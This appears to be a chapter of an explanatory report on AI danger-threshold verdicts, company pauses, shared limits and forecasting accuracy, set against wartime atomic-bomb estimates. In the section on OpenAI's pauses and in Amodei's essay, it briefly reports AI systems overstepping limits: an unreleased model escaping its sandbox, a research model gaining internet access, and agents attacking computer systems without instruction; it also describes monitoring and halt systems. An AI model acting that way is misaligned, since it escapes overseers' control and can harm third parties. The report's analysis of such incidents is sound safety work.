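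A finding that a model has not reached a danger threshold can also be less reassuring than it sounds, because of how the threshold is worded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks only if it can automate the work, although AI might make human attackers far more effective well before that. According to the commentary, it is also very unclear how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards against misuse are good enough.

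### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card (the report a company publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one.

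MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's identical verdict on the previous model, describes the question behind the higher threshold as whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised expertise. To answer it, Anthropic had to compare the model with a small number of highly trained people, which is harder than scoring it on an exam.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Suppose models could be scored on a single scale, with the threshold at 100, and the company starts preparing stronger safeguards at 80. If each model scores about 8 points more than the last, a company that sees a score of 82 can expect two more models below the threshold, and it has that long to prepare. But if a model that scored 78 is followed by one that scores 105, the company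 learns that it needs the safeguards only after it has trained the model that requires them. The earlier findings that the threshold had not been reached would all have been correct, but would have given no warning. Real capabilities don't fit on one scale, so a company may not know how close its last model came to the threshold.

MCNAIR's review gives another reason for doubt. Anthropic's verdict on the previous model relied heavily on tests that take a lot of human work, and the newest automated test MCNAIR knew of dated from May, when Anthropic released an older model. Slow tests are a problem when models follow each other quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and had to reach a verdict on its successor by November.

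The table compares this verdict with the one that the German army received.

| | Germany, winter of 1941–42 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the verdict | Scientists working on the project | The company that built the model |
| Who acts on it | The army, which was paying them | The same company |
| Who gains from "not yet" | The army saves resources; the physicists avoid a bomb project but may lose funds and exemptions from military service | The company can sell the model |
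| Who can check it | Hardly anyone, because the work was secret | Outside reviewers, largely from published evidence |
| How long it stands | For the rest of the war, as it turned out | Until the next model |
| What follows | No bomb project; reactor research continues | Release to selected customers; development continues |

The two cases differ most in their incentives. German scientists who wanted money and exemptions had a reason to make the bomb sound closer than it was, so their report that it would not be ready soon went partly against their own interest. Anthropic's verdict was in its own interest. The company charges customers for Mythos 5.2, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion in the same month, in the largest stock market launch on record. The verdict could still be right. Mowshowitz,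 who criticises the company freely, reached the same one, and Anthropic had already accepted the less convenient finding that Opus 5.5 had reached the lower threshold. But outside checks matter more than they would if the company lost money by saying "not yet".

Outsiders can only partly check such a finding. MCNAIR assessed the evidence that Anthropic chose to make public. An outsider can notice that a test is old or badly designed but can't easily discover an ability that the company's testers missed.

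Anthropic still took some precautions after its finding. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is capable enough in biology and cybersecurity to be used for harm, so only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. Anthropic offered one model from the previous generation in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) explains that the form for general use had additional safeguards against certain tasks in these two fields. These are more precautions than Heisenberg took with his reactor. Still, the finding let Anthropic put off whatever the higher threshold would have required, and the company went on developing more capable models.

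### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their most advanced work, and as far as the companies' explanations show, neither did so because a model had crossed a threshold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company runs models it does not yet trust.

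By September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui thought an agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed computers to serve customers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

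OpenAI paused again by itself after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, gives the details OpenAI released on 25 September. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier one. It said it would not resume the training run in question and might pause again in future. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running throughout.

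According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough, and the company reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. Under a threshold alone, a company adds safeguards only after it has evidence of danger. Requiring a safety case shifts some of the burden of proof, because the company needs evidence of safety before it goes ahead.

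The two pauses show that OpenAI will stop briefly when something has already gone wrong. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a danger were only forecast. Pausing for eleven days after a real lapse also falls well short of restraint as defined earlier, since OpenAI always meant to build the models.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic slowed down even though no incident of its own had forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slowing down in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a call to slow down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He had changed his mind because AI had since begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to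 attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

This timeline affects when to slow down. The biologists made their appeal about mirror-image bacteria early, whereas Amodei thinks extra time is useful only once the danger is close enough to study. He may be right about the research, but waiting also means asking companies to slow down just when they are closest to the reward.

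In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it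 has better filters against misuse.

He still rejected stopping AI development, calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group added that its model probably underestimates the postponement slightly. The delay affects one large training run while Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can presumably apply much of what it learns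 in the meantime to the model when training starts.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to one model after another. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effects of this wait and of the longer 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require.

| Measure | Estimate by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
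| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |

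In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two", and none of these figures comes close. But they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI would speed up its development. If that model exaggerates how fast AI will develop, both sets of estimates are wrong. Their explanation for the small effect is more robust. During the wait, researchers keep working with the company's previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

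Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he thought its proposal amounted to slowing to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revised the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver needs to stop. He assumed that six more generations of models would follow once AI was improving itself, which he considered optimistic. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days.

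Amodei and his critics measure the same six weeks against different things. If the next company is three months behind, six weeks is about half of Anthropic's lead, a real sacrifice. But the danger depends on when anyone builds such a system, and by that measure the sacrifice achieves very little. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, thought the critics were overlooking other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If those researchers find something useful, the days gained will be a poor measure of what Anthropic achieved.

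Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection to Amodei's defence of building frontier models. Amodei argues that a careful company can raise the whole industry's standards, and admits that this works best if the company leads, which also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that the safety standards it is racing towards are "still woefully inadequate". He also says Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland's group thinks making them very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

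This disagreement depends on a second question of feasibility, which is whether people can make powerful AI safe in the time available. Amodei thinks they can, and that view allows Anthropic to continue. Nobody has a test for this like those companies run for biology, and his promise to stop if he changes his mind depends on his and his colleagues' own judgement.

### Where to put a shared limit

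A company that slows down alone mostly falls behind its competitors, so several proposals now call for limits that would bind every company. Amodei wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

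Rivals can keep to a limit only if they can measure it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Its advantage is that every company can calculate it, whereas deciding if a model could replace a weapons expert takes judgement.

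Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for results. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable, and so more dangerous, without changing the model's perplexity.

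Kaplan's objection is strong if perplexity is the only limit, but weaker if it is one of several. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power may be easier to count, and limiting it doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous capability when it appears, but a limit would also restrict harmless research. The physicists of 1941 at least agreed on what quantity they had to estimate, which AI companies have yet to do.

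They have made more progress on checking each other. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access employees have, and the evaluators have since started. If they confirmed that a training run had not begun, a rival could believe them. Altman and Amodei would still need their governments' help with much of the rest, because some forms of coordination between competitors are, as Amodei notes, "legally challenging".

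### What the cryptography statement told rivals

On 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that a danger had arrived. They disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

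Other people could check this finding, because a company that has found a weakness can show it to an expert. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Nobody can check a finding that a danger has not been reached in the same way, because the company can only show the tests in which no dangerous ability appeared.

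The companies kept the method secret but revealed that one exists, much as every government learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a rival's decision. Suppose ten algorithms are in wide use, searching one of them for a weakness costs a rival $5 million, and finding a weakness is worth $100 million. Before the announcement, the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that current AI could break exactly one of the ten. Each algorithm then has a 2% chance of being the weak one, so searching it is worth $2 million on average, and the rival doesn't search. Once the rival knows that one of them is weak, the chance for each rises to 10% and the search is worth $10 million, twice what it costs. Because the companies withheld the algorithm's name, the rival can't go straight to it, but it now has a reason to search.

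Reassurances narrow the search further. If the rival can exclude five of the ten algorithms, each of the others has a 20% chance. The companies had already said that the newer standards were safe. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which protects online finance. The public needed to hear this because the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply, but it was also useful to anyone deciding where to look. So was the news that two companies had succeeded separately, because it suggested that the result did not depend on one exceptional model or one lucky idea.

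Silence might not have kept the secret for long. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. A foreign analyst could have drawn a conclusion from that, as Flerov did in 1942 when he noticed that physics papers had stopped appearing.

The announcement also helped defenders, who can protect themselves by switching to the newer standards without knowing the method. People in 1945 had no such remedy against a bomb. How much the announcement helped depends on whether defenders switch before a rival repeats the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, may need until the middle of 2027 to finish their own switch. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a rival could repeat the discovery at about the same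 time, while slower organisations are still using the old algorithms.

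## How often are verdicts that something is out of reach wrong?

Organisations that had not replaced the older cryptography by December 2026 were relying on an estimate that nobody could break it. Heisenberg also relied on an estimate when he continued working on his reactor. People who hold back or skip precautions because something seems out of reach may have to change their plans as soon as the estimate changes, so it matters how often and how soon such estimates turn out to be wrong.

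Some estimates are wrong from the start, like Chadwick's 1939 estimate of a ton of uranium-235, while others are right when made but go out of date as people learn more. A verdict by Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, had elements of both. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms and put in far more energy than they got out. He was right about those experiments, but he went on to dismiss the whole idea of atomic power. Szilard, who later recalled that experts who declared something impossible had always irritated him, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

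Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission five years after Rutherford's 1933 speech, and the first reactor started four years after that. An official who had asked him that year whether to plan for atomic power would have received advice that was good for only five years.

### How close were the wartime estimates?

Taken literally, Bohr's remark about turning the United States into one huge factory overstated the effort several hundredfold. The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of national output at its peak and, as Ord adds, 0.02% of the country's land. But when Bohr saw the project's scale, he joked that he had been right. Many famous predictions, like this one, are worded too loosely for anyone to judge whether they were correct.

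Verdicts that came with numbers are easier to check. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235, which ranged from 13 to 44 tons depending on his assumptions. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls estimated a pound or two. In 1941 the MAUD Committee estimated about 10 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much, though it would have worked with less, and Ord judges that the committee's estimate was roughly right.

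The committee did much worse on cost. It estimated that a separation plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. Ord treats the British plant as making enough uranium for ten bombs a year, but the committee promised three a month in its report. The American plants were making enough uranium-235 for one bomb every two months when the war ended, so the real error was even larger. The committee also put the running cost at $1.4 million per bomb, about a seventieth of the actual figure. Some of that gap arose because each bomb used more uranium than expected, but the estimate per kilogram was still too low by a factor of about 13.

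| Estimate | Predicted | Outcome | How the error made a bomb look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | Critical mass of at least 13 tons | Less than 100 kg was enough for a bomb | Much harder |
| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Critical mass of a pound or two | Many times more | Easier |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Plant for $20 million | At least $870 million | Much easier |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Material for a first bomb by end of 1943 | Summer of 1945 | Easier |
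| American committee, November 1941 | $80–130 million | $1.83 billion | Much easier |
| American committee, November 1941 | Three to four years | Three years and eight months | About right |
| Japanese navy committee, March 1943 | No American bomb during the war | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Harder |

The American committee was right about how long the bomb would take, but the programme cost 14 to 23 times what the committee had expected. Ord's account of the timetable suggests why. Officials wanted a bomb before the war ended, and they had enough money to put more into whichever type was falling behind. The uranium and plutonium bombs posed very different problems, yet the Americans dropped them within three days of each other. With a smaller budget, the programme would probably have run late instead of exceeding its expected cost.

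Heisenberg, by contrast, wrote to Jungk in January 1957 that the Germans had estimated the technical effort to be "even rather larger" than it turned out to be. Nobody can check this, because he seems never to have put a figure on the cost. He may have been pessimistic before he had any reason to be. In an earlier letter to Jungk, he recalled a "gut feeling" in 1939 that the difficulties would be extremely great, although he had not yet thought about them.

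An overestimate would not have made Heisenberg wrong about Germany, because a uranium bomb was beyond German means even on an accurate estimate. An overestimate was more likely to mislead him about the Americans. He recalled that in the summer of 1944 an emissary from Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told him that spies had reported the Americans were close to dropping an atomic bomb on Germany. Heisenberg replied that this was still very unlikely because of the enormous effort required, but that he could not completely rule it out. The Americans tested a bomb about a year later, after Germany had surrendered. His answer was right about Germany, but a government that relied on it for more than a year would have been badly wrong.

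### Mistakes that stop people from checking

Pessimistic errors can last much longer than optimistic ones, because people who think something is hopeless don't do the work that would prove them wrong. Optimistic errors helped to start the American project, but people corrected them once the bills came in. British and German scientists both mismeasured graphite, one of the materials they considered for a reactor, and gave up on it. Ord observes that once they had a wrong result, it was hard for them to see a need to try again. The Americans eventually told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it. In 1940, Soviet physicists made an error that seemed to put a reactor out of their reach. They corrected it only in 1943, after spies had reported on the British and American work.

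Some wartime verdicts were proved wrong only after the bomb had been built. American, British and Soviet teams all tried one method of separating uranium isotopes and abandoned it as impractical. After the war, small groups got it to work with fairly minor changes, and it became the most efficient method.

Better information would not always have helped. The Americans discovered a serious difficulty with the plutonium bomb only after committing to it, and by then they had an idea that led to a solution. Ord thinks they might well have abandoned plutonium if they had known about the difficulty from the start. A physicist can correctly identify an obstacle and still reach the wrong verdict, because he does not yet know how others will solve it.

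These cases also make it hard to count pessimistic errors. We know the Japanese committee was wrong about the Americans because the Americans went ahead and built a bomb. If every government had decided in 1941 that a bomb would take too long, there would have been no bomb in 1945, and historians might have concluded that the governments were right.

### What forecasters expected of AI

AI forecasts are easier to score because many people now write them down with probabilities and dates. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers so far.

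Four of them concerned what AI would achieve. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

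| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When an event given a 9% chance happens, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because about one in eleven such events should happen. But here all four events happened. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts', however closely the events were linked. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

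They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not simply expect all new technology to take a long time.

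Scores have kept rising quickly since then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8% in the paper that introduced the test in January 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The newer model could use tools, so the comparison is not exact, but a rise of 66 points in 22 months is far too large to plausibly come from tools alone. The 8% was a correct measurement, and a reader would have gone wrong only by treating it as a sign of what AI could not do in 2026.

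Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress even over a few weeks. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

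### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest recent example of a mistaken "not yet" is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that two bodies responsible for the checking software endorsed it the next day.

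In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low figures pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, or argued that current AI could not produce deep new concepts. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Alpöge announced his proof 17 months after that remark.

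Forecasters did no better on the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, as late as July 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. He thinks they really expected a proof somewhat earlier, since many users rarely update their numbers, but nowhere near 2026. Claude also did badly. When asked how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

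Many of the experts on the panel could still be technically right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who noticed that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. Under those rules, the Riemann hypothesis can't count as solved before late 2028. A low figure for 2027 based on the waiting period was a good forecast about the prize, but it would have misled a policymaker who took it as a forecast of what AI could do by then.

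Mayland's 40% was about twice the panel's median. The strongest influence on him was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports later identified it as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many forecasters dismissed the statement or had not heard of it. By September 2026 Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, was discussing a group of new papers on those equations, for which mathematicians claimed to have computer-checked proofs. Hassabis's year and a half ended that summer, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November. As a forecast for AI in general, his was at most a few months too early, whereas forecasters on Metaculus were wrong about Riemann by about nine years.

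Forecasters who have just been surprised may overshoot. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Within a week, bettors in a real-money market raised the implied chance that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction.

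### Forecasts that came too early

Experts have also expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. A sceptic could fairly cite that prediction in reply to Hinton's present warnings.

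A more careful example comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with laboratory work that might be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone on tasks in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

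Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group (about 21 people) would complete the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) did so, and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was well designed and is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters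 had expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, which is within that range. So although they clearly misjudged how many people would succeed with AI, their estimate of how much it would help may have been closer.

Newer models have replaced the ones in the trial, which most people no longer use. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and Anthropic has since treated one of its models as having reached its lower threshold for biological weapons. Neither point makes the trial wrong about the models it tested.

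Forecasters have sometimes been about right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined predictions in its survey for 2025 were close on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In answer to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, Metaculus users gave AI only a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the middle of 2025. They were also right, though few people will remember that forecast.

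### Why famous mistakes are a poor guide

People still quote Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because he turned out to be wrong. Many physicists in the 1930s must have called some other scheme hopeless and been right, and nobody quotes them. If we judge experts by the predictions that people retell, they will seem to be wrong much more often than they are.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose experts declare 1,000 things out of reach for the next ten years, and 900 of those verdicts prove correct. Mistakes make good stories, so writers later retell half of them but only one in fifty of the correct verdicts. Readers then come across 50 mistakes and 18 correct verdicts, and they might conclude that nearly three quarters of such verdicts are wrong, when only a tenth are.

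Stories about hype have the same problem. Simon's forecast is famous because it failed, and someone arguing that AI always disappoints can find as many examples as someone arguing that experts always underestimate it.

A fair sample would include every verdict of a certain kind, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. Each would need a date and a clear test of success, so nobody could later dispute what "solved" or "one huge factory" meant. Probabilities would be better than a plain yes or no, because we could then check whether things forecasters called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. Someone would also have to record the dull cases in which nothing happened.

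The 2022 tournament comes closest to this, but the 38 questions that have resolved are the ones with early dates, so they can't show how well the same people forecast over decades. The four AI results also all depended on the same rapid progress in AI that could work with text and mathematics, so we should probably count them as one or two surprises instead of four.

Across all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. This was partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen. "Not yet" is therefore a good default in general, but recent progress in AI is an exception. We can't tell from the tournament how long the exception will last. The results also give little help in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe, because the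 most accurate short-term forecasters' views on long-term risks were not noticeably different from those of the others.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* is another test, still under way. When the panel published its first results in November 2025, the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel's experts rejected such early dates. The average expert gave only a 23% chance that AI would progress by 2030 at anything like the speed the companies described. Experts' forecasts on several narrower questions have since proved too slow, but that does not prove the companies right about the larger one.

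### How long does a correct verdict last?

An expert's verdict that something is out of reach can be correct when made and wrong soon after. Suppose a company correctly finds that its model lacks some dangerous capability, and that each later model has a 10% chance of acquiring it if no earlier one has. The chance that the finding still holds is 90% for the next model, but only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, for all of the next six. Anyone still relying on the original finding by then has about a 47% chance of being wrong.

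How quickly a verdict goes out of date depends on how often the facts change. The German verdict of 1941 held for the rest of the war because a bomb required factories, materials and labour, and Germany was running out of all three. A verdict about AI can go out of date sooner, because a developer can train a better model in months. AI companies also publish and sell their work, so a rival can often learn what has become possible at about the same time as everyone else.

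Rechecking a verdict also takes time. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment on 22 August 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. That is quick for a trial of this size, but if new models came out two months apart, as Anthropic's last two Mythos models did, the tested model would be at least two versions out of date by publication.
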